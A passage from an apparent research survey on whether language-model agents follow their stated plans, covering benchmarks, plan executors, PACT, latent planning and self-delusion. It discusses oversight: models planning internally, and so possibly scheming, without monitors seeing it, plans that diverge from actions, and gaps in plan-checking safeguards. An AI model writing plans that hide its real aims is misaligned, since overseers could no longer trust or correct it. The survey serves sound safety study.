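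Agents followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73 per cent of its shortest plans, 39 per cent of those with four or five steps, and 10 per cent of those with eight to ten. Because a plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step in order, this rate falls with length even when the agent is equally reliable at every step. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step in order would follow 33 per cent of five-step plans and 11 per cent of ten-step plans, close to DeepSeek-V4's results. On ALFWorld, the drop is too steep to be explained by a constant chance per step. Gemma followed 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps but only 5 per cent of those with six or seven, where a constant chance would give about 36 per cent.

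An agent can have good reason to depart from its plan. In another printed run, the agent needed two pillows and found both on the same armchair, so it had no reason to carry out the planned search for the second one. The measurements are also noisy. Two people read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on whether the agent had kept its plan in only 71 of them. The program's verdicts matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other, so the averages are more reliable than the verdict on any single run.

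The grades given to ALFWorld plans were a poor guide to success. A language model graded the plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what the agent did next. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when they were only part of the prompt, yet the agent solved 48 per cent of the tasks. Within each model and way of executing plans, the correlation between a plan's grade and success on the task was never above 0.18. However, most plans scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, so the result doesn't show that plan quality is unimportant.

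### What enforcing a plan adds

Oota and colleagues also built programs, called executors, that make the plan control what happens next. The simplest gives the model the steps of a fixed plan one at a time. Another revises the remaining steps as it goes. The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers (further calls to the same model). The search executor has the model write up to four complete plans, runs each from a fresh start, and asks a judge to pick the best run without telling it which ones succeeded.

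In the headline result, enforcement raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The higher figure comes from the search executor, which tried an average of 3.3 plans per task, so the other executors' results better indicate the effect of enforcing a single plan. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Model | Plan only in the prompt | Fixed plan | Hierarchical | Search |
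|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| | Gemma 4 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Holding DeepSeek-V4 to one fixed plan raised its ALFWorld score by 7.6 points, about a sixth of the headline gain, but lowered its WebArena score by 10 points. A fixed plan produced a large gain only for Gemma on ALFWorld. Revising the remaining steps of the plan raised DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld score to 63.3 per cent.

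Oota and colleagues tested how much of the search executor's lead came from repeated attempts by running the agent three times without a plan and letting the same judge choose among the runs. DeepSeek-V4 scored 44.0 per cent with one run and 52.6 per cent with three. A perfect choice among the three runs would have reached only 60.0 per cent, so extra attempts without a plan explain little of the 92 per cent.

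But extra attempts help an agent more when its success rate is already higher. If three independent attempts each succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time, as the fixed-plan executor does, at least one would succeed 91 per cent of the time. This is an upper limit, because real attempts at the same task are less independent and the judge makes mistakes. A fairer control would run the fixed-plan executor three times with the same judge. The hierarchical executor's 84 per cent is better evidence that the way a plan is executed matters, because it comes from one attempt per task, although that executor also makes many more calls to the model. The search executor also needs an environment that can be reset, so it doesn't suit tasks in which the agent sends emails or deletes files.

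Enforcing a plan doesn't ensure the agent finishes it. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 did best with the hierarchical executor, fixing 44 per cent of the bugs. Yet in the one run for which Oota and colleagues report how many planned steps were completed, it carried out only about 2 of nearly 14 per task before its budget ran out. The early steps may have been the ones that mattered, or the agent may have fixed the bug while working on a step meant for something else.

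### When a person writes the plan

Many programming agents work from a plan that a person has put in the system prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied how models follow such plans in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read, edit and run code. They analysed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix real bugs under eight plan settings. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The models didn't write these plans, so the study measures how well they follow instructions. They may treat their own plans differently.

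The study scores each attempt on three counts. *Coverage* is the share of planned phases that appear at all. *Order* is the largest number of phases whose first appearances come in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the attempt combined, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The compliance score is their geometric mean:

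$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}.$$

In one printed attempt, the agent began to reproduce the bug at step 1, first navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. It covered all four phases and added no others, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Navigation came late but the other three phases were in the right order, so order is 3/4. The compliance score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, which is high given that the agent wrote a test for the bug before looking through the code and the attempt failed. An agent that only navigates and patches scores 0.63, because the two missing phases reduce both coverage and order to a half.

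Removing the plan tests whether it affects what a model does. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, but the size of the drop didn't match how closely they had followed it. Devstral-small, a coding model, had followed the standard plan closely, and without any plan it mostly went through the same four phases in the same order. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least but lost the most without it. With no plan, R1 and the related DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching. A plan can therefore have a large effect on a model that follows it poorly and little effect on one that follows it closely.

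An incomplete plan often led to worse results than no plan. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced and fixed fewer bugs than they did with no plan. They apparently treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, which it normally used to catch bad patches.

The broad claim that a poor plan is worse than no plan is less well supported, because it rests partly on DeepSeek-R1. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 attempts, writing them as plain text until the program stopped. The same thing happened in 413 attempts when the plan only added a request for a summary of the changes at the end, which should have been harmless. R1's failures therefore seem to have had more to do with how easily a new prompt disrupted its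 tool use than with the quality of the plan. DeepSeek-V3's performance, by contrast, fell only slightly when the plan left out validation.

Sensible additions could also hurt performance. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests before navigating and again after validating. Results barely changed for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests unprompted. DeepSeek-V3 fixed noticeably fewer bugs, probably because the long test output at the start led it to start setting up the test environment.

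Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as the context fills with code and error messages. However, compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so the other three must have benefited in a way the compliance score doesn't measure. Random variation is also a concern, because each model seems to have tried each bug three times with the standard plan but only once in each of the other seven settings. That would account for the total of 21,120 runs (528 bugs × four models × ten runs). The reminders still helped when Liu and colleagues looked only at bugs with the same outcome in all three standard runs.

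They advise against training agents to maximise compliance, because closer compliance doesn't necessarily mean more success. GPT-5 mini, for example, skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its failed attempts were, if anything, more compliant than its successful ones.

### Changing the plan while everything else stays fixed

RLAD's adherence test comes closer to measuring causal use of strategies that a model wrote itself. Qu and colleagues asked o4-mini a yes-or-no question about 200 pairs, each with a solution and an abstraction: did the solution closely follow the abstraction? Some solutions came from a solver that had read that abstraction, a different one, or none, and a fourth group consisted of similar earlier solutions to the problem. o4-mini answered "yes" most often when the solver had read the abstraction in question.

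The comparison with solutions written without an abstraction is the valuable part because it accounts for the possibility that the solver would have used the method anyway. The abstraction evidently changed what the solver wrote, but the change may have been superficial. A judge could easily mistake repeating the abstraction's vocabulary, as in the solution about the divisors of 2025, for following the abstraction. The test also doesn't show that the abstraction changed the answer. RLAD's reward masking is meant to stop the solver from ignoring abstractions, but Qu and colleagues didn't compare adherence with and without the masking.

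*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot control, isolates the plan's causal effect on the actions more cleanly. One part of the model plans a series of waypoints, and another part produces the movements. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm, the state of the gripper and the time allowed. The part that produces the movements also receives the camera images and the instruction. Because the plans are numbers rather than sentences, Xie and colleagues could erase a target exactly by replacing it with the arm's current position, while keeping the images, the instruction and the random noise the same.

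Erasing the targets changed the movements only 0.6 per cent as much as drawing new random noise did, and the success rate stayed at 91.0 per cent over 500 simulated runs of ten long tasks. The model did respond to other inputs, including the time allowed for each movement, so it used part of the plan but ignored the targets. It had learned from demonstrations in which the images and the instruction already made the right movement clear, so it could produce that movement without the targets.

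The first attempted fix fed the target directly into every layer of the part that moves the arm. The movements then depended heavily on the plan, but the success rate fell to 15 per cent. During training, the distance from the current position to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements the model has to predict, so the model could get the movements right by copying that distance, without learning to correct itself from the camera. When Xie and colleagues changed the camera image, this version responded only about a quarter as much as the original.

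The repair that worked made the target less exact. In training, Xie and colleagues added noise to the target and hid it altogether 15 per cent of the time. They also let the new connection act only during the early, coarse stage of producing a movement. Success rose from 91.0 to 96.2 per cent, though part of that rise may be due to chance because they trained each version only once. Erasing the targets now lowered success by 7.4 points, to nearly 89 per cent, so the retrained model used the plan without depending on it for most tasks. The failed version shows that an agent can depend strongly on its plan and still fail at its tasks.

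### Valid plans and contrary actions

Phone agents sometimes state the right next step and then do something else. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stated it would tap a visible plus button and then issued a command to launch an app. Another stated it would swipe down but swiped up. Each plan covered a single action, so the mismatches did not come from losing track of a plan over many steps.

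When a model states a correct plan but takes the wrong action, ordinary GRPO penalises both. PACT uses a program to find these responses by comparing the plan and the action with the correct action for each screen, which is included in the training data. It then sets the negative advantage on the plan to zero and trains the model, with the same reasoning in its context, to prefer the correct action to the one it took.

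To test only the second step, from plan to action, Cai and colleagues took 23 screens on which the original model had stated a valid plan and then launched an app instead. They gave both the original model and the PACT model the original's exact reasoning and let them produce only the action. The original chose correctly on 13 screens and the PACT model on all 23. Since both had the same plan, this is good evidence that the training improved this step. The original's 13 correct answers are puzzling, because it had failed on all 23 screens before, and with no randomness in the sampling the same text should lead to the same action. Something in the setup must have differed slightly, which suggests that a small change was enough to correct many of these errors.

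The full method raised success on AndroidWorld from 60.3 to 69.0 per cent (from 70 to 80 of the 116 tasks). On a separate set of recorded phone screens, the share of actions that matched the stated plan rose from 83.7 to 89.7 per cent, counting only cases the automatic check could assess.

Rewarding only agreement between plan and action doesn't ensure that either is correct, because a model can earn the reward by changing either one. If it's going to launch the wrong app, it can write "launch the app" first, and the plan and action will agree. Cai and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they compared PACT with a version that repaired actions but didn't protect plans. Both versions did what they had said they would on all 24 difficult screens, but the plan was right on 18 screens for PACT and only 13 for the other version.

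Training only the actions can also make the plans less informative about what the model will do. One version learned to prefer the correct action whenever its own action was wrong, whether or not its plan had been right. Its success on AndroidWorld rose slightly, to 61.2 per cent, but agreement between its plans and actions fell from 83.7 to 80.0 per cent. When the agent also received an instruction for each step, agreement fell more, from 86.4 to 78.5 per cent.

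### Plans that the model doesn't write down

A model can also plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for an unwritten plan. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word or idea. The same representation must also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Reading a future word from the model's internal activity isn't enough to show planning, because information can be present without having any effect.

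In their simplest test, a model continues the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but to write "an" the model must already have chosen a word that begins with a vowel. Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

To look for the cause, Hanna and Ameisen used small auxiliary networks that break the model's internal activity into features, most of which stand for a single concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. This test uses the same logic as erasing the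 robot's targets, but applies it to a plan inside the model.

These plans reach only a word or two ahead. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often represented a rhyme internally early on, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Secretly organising a twenty-step task would require much more planning than this. Still, the ability grew with model size, and the largest model whose internal features Hanna and Ameisen examined has only 14 billion parameters. They point out that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

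### Reading plans to oversee a model

People who oversee an agent may want to read its plan so they can stop a bad action before it happens, or correct the plan and let the agent continue. Correcting the plan works only if the agent follows it. Before Xie and colleagues' robot was retrained, correcting a wrong target in its plan would hardly have changed where the arm went. The Crafter agent that Paglieri and colleagues trained is more encouraging, since it carried out plans that a person had substituted for its own.

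A plan with no causal effect on the action may still predict it, because the same model produced both from the same observation. The mug plan, for example, would have let a reader predict exactly what the model did. But such predictions can fail as soon as the model has a reason to write one thing and do another, which is the situation an overseer most needs to detect. Long agreement on routine tasks is little evidence that the plan would match the action in that situation, because the two would agree on routine tasks anyway. A stated plan is therefore dependable information only if it drives the action.

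Training can further weaken the connection between the plan and the actions. A reward for the text of a plan, such as SAGE's critic score, can improve how the plan reads without changing what the agent does. Comparing the actions with the plan, as StraTA's self-judgment does, isn't a complete safeguard, because an agent trained to follow its plans could do so by writing vaguer ones.

As models grow, their written plans may also leave out more of what determines their actions. This could happen if the trend that Hanna and Ameisen found continues in much larger models, but they measured the planning of single words, and it is a large step from there to the planning of actions.

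Training an agent to follow its plans, or forcing it to, can restore some of the plans' value. PACT shows that training can make actions match plans more often while also raising success, provided that it uses correct actions to decide whether to change the plan or the action. The remaining gap is large for an agent that takes many steps. If 89.7 per cent of actions match their plans after training and the mismatches are independent, all the actions in a 20-step task match about 11 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent before training.

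A program outside the model could further reduce the mismatch between the stated plan and the agent's actions. Cai and colleagues already use simple rules to extract the intended action from the agent's text and compare it with the action it takes. The program could apply such rules before each action and hold back any that contradicts the plan. The plan would then constrain the action even if it had no influence inside the model. This only works when the plan is specific enough to contradict, and it would miss a harmful aim that the agent pursued through a series of accurately described, harmless-looking steps. It also makes it harder for the agent to depart from its original plan, even when that plan is mistaken.

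## When the stated strategy is wrong

Suppose a program has stopped working, and the fault is either in its code or in its configuration file. An agent writes the strategy "fix the code". If the fault is in the configuration file, an agent that follows this strategy won't find the fault until it changes the strategy, while an agent that ignores it may find the fault by chance. So the more faithfully an agent follows its strategies, the more a wrong one hurts its performance. Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan can even make a programming agent perform worse than it would with no plan.

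A faithful solver can come to harm in three ways:

- **Self-delusion:** the model treats its own strategy as evidence about the task. Having written "fix the code", it carries on as if someone had already traced the fault to the code.
- **Self-conditioning:** the model errs more because its input contains its own earlier errors. After several botched edits, it is more likely to botch the next one.
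- **Overcommitment:** the model keeps to a strategy that events have overtaken. A test shows that the code is fine, and the agent goes on editing it.

All three can produce the same stubborn behaviour, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Reading one's own plan as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, set out the argument for self-delusion. It concerns models that learn by predicting what experts do and then act by following their own predictions. Applied to written plans, it has four premises:

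1. The model learned to write plans by predicting those of people who often knew things that the text left out, such as what an error log said.
2. Those people's plans depended on what they knew, so a reader can infer some of it from the plan.
3. The model writes its own plan without that knowledge.
4. The model then reads its own plan just as it would read an expert's.

It follows that the model will infer facts from a plan that contains no information about them.

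Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Let the two faults be equally likely, and let plan A be "fix the code". Experts who have read the log write plan A for 90 per cent of code faults and 10 per cent of configuration faults. When an expert writes plan A, the probability that the fault is in the code is

$$P(\text{code} \mid A) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

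Suppose the model writes plan A without having seen the log. Its choice didn't depend on where the fault is, so the probability that the fault is where plan A assumes is still 0.5. If the model then treats the plan as if an expert had written it, it assigns a probability of 0.9.

Statisticians distinguish two operations here. *Conditioning*, in their sense, means updating a belief because of something observed. An *intervention* sets a quantity from outside, which cuts its link to whatever normally causes it. The notation for an intervention is do(A), and

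$$P(\text{code} \mid \mathrm{do}(A)) = P(\text{code}) = 0.5.$$

The agent should treat its own plan as an intervention and learn only from what happens when it carries the plan out.

The false belief also makes later evidence less effective. Suppose the model runs a test and gets a result that is four times as likely with a configuration fault as with a code fault. The probability of a code fault should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The deluded model starts at 0.9 and falls only to about 0.69, so it goes on editing the code.

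Ortega and colleagues illustrate repeated choices with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model of this expert doesn't know which machine is best. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, playing a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay divides those odds by 3, so a losing play still doubles them overall.

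In two of the three printed runs of this kind, the model settled on a wrong machine. In one, it played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. In all three runs that treated choices as interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end. All these runs use exact probability models with no neural network, so they show that the error follows from the premises, but not how often language models make it.

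### Where the premises fail

If the agent can read the log, it knows what the experts knew and has nothing left to infer from the plan. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible whenever observations are informative enough. A person who writes "use modular arithmetic" at the top of a solution to a mathematics problem has usually solved it already. For a model that hasn't solved the problem, that knowledge is effectively hidden, even though the problem's text determines the answer. If this extension of the formal argument is right, self-delusion can affect mathematics too.

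A plan can also make something true. An agent that decides to store its results in a database is right to assume in later steps that there will be a database. But one sentence can contain both a decision and a guess. An agent that plans to "fix the code" has decided to work on the code and assumed that the fault is there. A strategy that listed its assumptions separately would at least show the solver what it still has to check.

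The premise that the model reads its own plan as an expert's can fail after further training. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, showed this with a small transformer and a padlock game. The player has to set 15 switches to a secret code. Ten of the settings are the same in every game and five change at random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock, so it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock too. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled. This largely removed its false confidence, as the KL divergence between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the training couldn't reveal the five random settings.

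Reinforcement learning with strategies gives similar feedback, because the solver acts on strategies the model wrote and gets no reward when a confident guess fails. In the invented example, an agent that edits the code without checking succeeds half the time, while one that looks for the log first does better, so training should favour looking first. In RLAD, the untrained model lost accuracy on AMC 2023 when it received abstractions, but the trained solver did not. This feedback could be one reason, though the solver may simply have learned to use abstractions better. The correction depends on the training tasks. If a model's strategies are right 95 per cent of the time in training and 60 per cent of the time on harder tasks, it will probably trust them too much on the harder ones.

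Some training may make the problem worse. For example, the plans in PTA-GRPO's supervised stage are summaries of finished solutions, so they are written with hindsight. The model trains on thousands of plans that lead straight to the answer, but later has to write its own without that hindsight. It could easily learn to treat a plan it has already written as established fact. RLAD's first abstractions also come from finished attempts. The solver isn't trained at this stage, so the main risk is that the generator learns to sound as sure as someone who has seen the solution. The agent that taught planning in the Crafter experiments wrote its plans before acting, so those plans don't contain this hindsight.

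This is an inference from how the data are made. Nobody has shown that hindsight in warm-start plans harms these methods, and PTA-GRPO did far worse without its supervised stage. There is some evidence that text from successful attempts contains more than it appears to. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested a model on problems whose answers are arithmetic expressions. The model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of attempts when given only the numbers and the first operation, and in 99.8 per cent when given a passage of natural language from a successful attempt. A summary would convey less than the original passage but could still convey some of the solution.

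Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error that affects which plan a model writes. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will usually start with a heart because random players usually fail to follow a first diamond with two more, even though the model itself would do so correctly.

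Training the model on its own wins gradually fixes this. The odds of starting with a diamond are 1 to 2 at first and double with each round. RLAD's rejection fine-tuning of its generator works in much the same way, since it also keeps the successes and trains on them.

### Several plans instead of one

Writing several plans in parallel is a natural remedy for self-delusion. In the invented example, a model without the log writes "fix the code" half the time. Four separate plans will all agree only 12.5 per cent of the time, so they will usually reveal uncertainty that a single plan would not show. The model has to write them separately, because otherwise the first plan could influence the rest. Strategy-Guided Exploration uses a raised temperature for strategies, which may make the plans disagree more than the model's real uncertainty warrants.

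When the model is confidently wrong, it helps to use a planner with more information or to run a quick check before the agent acts. Parallel plans don't help, because they all make the same mistake. A separate planner doesn't automatically help either. A second copy of the model that hasn't read the log has no more information than the first, and the solver may be even more likely to treat its plan as an expert's.

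### Repeating errors already in the input

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measures self-conditioning with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the program names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan, so any mistake the model makes is in carrying it out.

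If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, the number of turns it can complete without a mistake half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

which is about 69 turns at 99 per cent accuracy. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. That implies an average accuracy of only about 95.5 per cent per turn, and accuracy did indeed fall as the runs went on.

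The input also gets longer with every turn, and that alone could explain the fall in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong, from none to all. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length explains part of the fall. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it had before, so the fall doesn't come from carrying a wrong total forward.

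Larger models performed better over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model produces the most likely continuation of its input, and a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

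Thinking before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them aim more at success than at continuing the text. It may also be because the program deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each time. In the thinking the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

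The other remedies had mixed results. Asking a model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Removing old turns from view worked much better, and the fewer turns the model could see, the longer it stayed accurate. This suits a running total because each turn needs only the latest value, but an agent that can no longer see its strategy loses the coordination the strategy was meant to provide.

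Deleting text from the agent's context also doesn't undo what the agent has done. If the agent has already rewritten half the code, deleting "fix the code" leaves it with a half-rewritten program and no record of how that happened. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports this problem in its title. It may be safer to replace the wrong strategy with a short account of what the agent tried and what changed as a result.

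A follow-up experiment supports replacing a wrong strategy over deleting it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger task of 400 easy steps that included a counter going up by 1 at each step. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's past counter values by 10. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high about 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, Serval also put a reminder of the correct value before every later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

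Continuing from the last value is a sensible way to count, so the persistence isn't surprising. The reminder came from a program that had the correct value, and no agent has such a program for its own strategy. Adding text to the input could also cause errors. A block of irrelevant text before each step made the counter fail in all 20 runs. When Serval repeated the rules before every step, the model soon made mistakes in another part of the task, which was to recognise records it had already seen. So repeating a strategy in every prompt may do harm, although reminders did help the programming agents that Liu and colleagues studied.

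These experiments all concern past errors in execution, so applying their results to wrong strategies is an inference. A wrong strategy could do less harm than past errors because it is one text at the start and doesn't create the long record of mistakes that drives self-conditioning. But it could also do more harm, because a thinking model can ignore its old answers, while a solver prompted to follow a strategy isn't supposed to ignore it.

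Evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read existing notes on failed runs and judged that in roughly 48 per cent of the failures on ALFWorld, 33 per cent on WebShop and 20 per cent on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the agent repeated earlier mistakes in a way that resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that can't do something will also fail at it repeatedly, whether or not it sees its earlier failures.

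### Committing before looking

An agent may also have to plan before it has the information it needs. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using a game in which the agent has to fetch a coin from a named room. The game has nine rooms, and the agent doesn't know how they connect. A committed planner guesses the missing connections and writes a complete route to the coin, then replans from its current room when the game rejects a move. A cautious planner uses only connections it has observed, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room and then plans again.

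Two hybrids fall between committing and being cautious. One commits at first and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. The other lets the model choose between the two. In some tests the planners also received statistics about the maps, for example that one room lies directly east of another 86 per cent of the time. The table shows average results for three models, each tested on 100 problems.

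| Planner | Failed attempts, no statistics | Model calls, no statistics | Failed attempts, with statistics | Model calls, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 2.80 | 3.79 | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.37 | – | – |
| Hybrid, cautious after failures | 1.66 | 4.08 | 1.05 | 2.87 |
| Hybrid, model chooses | 1.47 | 3.89 | 1.39 | 2.48 |

Every planner solved 99 or 100 per cent of the problems. Without statistics, the committed planner saved 13 per cent of the calls but failed almost three times per problem, which is too many failures for so small a saving. With statistics, it needed 42 per cent fewer calls than the cautious planner and still failed about 1.5 times per problem. This comparison isn't quite even, because the cautious planner never received the statistics. In a simplified version of ALFWorld, where the models could rely only on common sense, two of them saved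 about a third of the calls by committing, again with more failures.

Wrong plans did little harm in this game because a rejected move left the agent where it was and the limit on attempts was generous. The same failures could do more damage if each one sent an email or spoiled a laboratory sample. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend committing only when the agent has reliable background knowledge and failures are easy to undo. The statistics in their experiment were always accurate, so the results don't show how much inaccurate ones would worsen a committed planner's performance.

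Statistics in the prompt may lead a model to contradict facts it has been told or has observed. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which the model writes a formal description of the map and a separate program finds the route. Gemini 3 Flash contradicted such facts an average of 0.79 times per problem with the statistics in its prompt and 0.47 times without them. In some cases, it put a likely connection back into the map after observing that the connection was missing.

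The committed methods also reacted late. In 20 per cent of their planning rounds, a move took the agent to a different room from the one in its plan. The plan was already wrong, but the program kept executing it because the move itself had worked. In nearly all of these rounds, a later move failed. An agent would lose less if it compared each observation with what its plan predicted and replanned at the first mismatch.

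An agent can correct overcommitment by revising its plan, as the hybrid does when it turns cautious after failures. With statistics, the hybrid made about a third fewer failed attempts than the committed planner but used 13 per cent more calls. When the models chose their own approach, they failed nearly as often as the committed planner, so access to statistics seems to have encouraged them to commit. A strategy that never changes, like StraTA's, cannot be corrected this way, so it is safest when it assumes little about what the agent will find.

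Models can revise wrong beliefs when the environment contradicts them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined play in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, language models later corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about the rules. They never corrected the other 142, but those mistakes didn't prevent them from winning. A run that never corrected an important mistake would probably have failed and so been excluded from the sample.

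### Losing the place in a correct plan

An agent with a correct plan can still get stuck if it is wrong about which steps it has finished. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases from WebArena. In both, a single model updated its plan and chose the next action at every step.

One task was to reduce a product's price by 10 per cent. The agent worked out the new price and typed it in, but instead of saving the page it reduced the price again. It kept reducing the price until it reached the 30-step limit. In the other case, the agent had to find out how long a walk takes. It entered the start, the destination and the mode of travel but never clicked "Go". According to its plan, it had already clicked, so it waited for results until the run ended.

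This resembles Serval's counter more than a bad strategy. The agent carries its position in the plan from step to step, and once that position is wrong, each later step builds on the error. More planning wouldn't help, because the plan was fine. A program could check the page itself, for instance by comparing the saved price with the original, and report to the agent which steps are actually complete.

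Zambrano and colleagues favour a different remedy, in which one model call writes a fixed plan and another model, or another copy of the same one, carries it out. They compared the two designs on 158 tasks that five models without plans had failed in all 25 attempts. They ran each design five times per task, with plans written as numbered steps. The table shows how many tasks each design solved at least once and how often it succeeded on those tasks.

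| Model | Tasks solved, one agent | Success on those (%) | Tasks solved, fixed plan | Success on those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 42 | 8 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 8 | 55 | 4 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 39 | 9 | 53 |

With the fixed plan, two of the three models were more consistent but solved fewer tasks. Their success rate over all attempts was also slightly lower, while GPT-4.1 mini's was the same. When the planner wrote a short narrative instead of numbered steps, all three models were more consistent with the fixed plan, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini succeeded more often overall. These results come from a small number of tasks and from 2025 models.

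The difference between the two setups might also come from how often they planned, because the single agent replanned at every step while the separate planner wrote its plan once. Splitting the roles has its own risks. Li and colleagues found that planners and actors often disagree about the current state. On easy tasks, Zambrano and colleagues saw agents fail because they followed a detailed plan and looked for exact words that weren't on the page. A separate planner is therefore better for fixing bookkeeping failures than for fixing plans that rest on a wrong assumption.

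### Putting a wrong plan in place of the model's own

The cleanest test would be to replace an agent's own strategy with a plausible but wrong one and see whether the agent recovers. The closest experiments each differ from this in some way.

In *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025), reasoning models continued from the first 15 per cent of one of their own earlier outputs. Accuracy fell by up to 27.5 per cent on AIME 2024 when the earlier output had ended in a wrong answer, and rose by up to 20.2 per cent when it had ended in a correct one. Adding "wait" or "however" after the bad opening, to encourage the model to reconsider, didn't restore accuracy. This is good evidence that a bad start causes failure, because the researchers chose the start. But the opening of a chain of thought contains calculations as well as an approach, so part of the harm may come from calculation errors. *Lost at the Beginning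 of Reasoning* (2025) also found that a wrong first step usually went with a wrong final answer, but the difficulty of the problem could explain both.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that thinking protects models from their own errors. The results probably differ because the errors were in different places. In the running-total task, they were in earlier turns, and the model began its thinking afresh. Here, they were in the thinking. A strategy in the prompt is an intermediate case, because the model can think about it before acting but starts from instructions on what to do.

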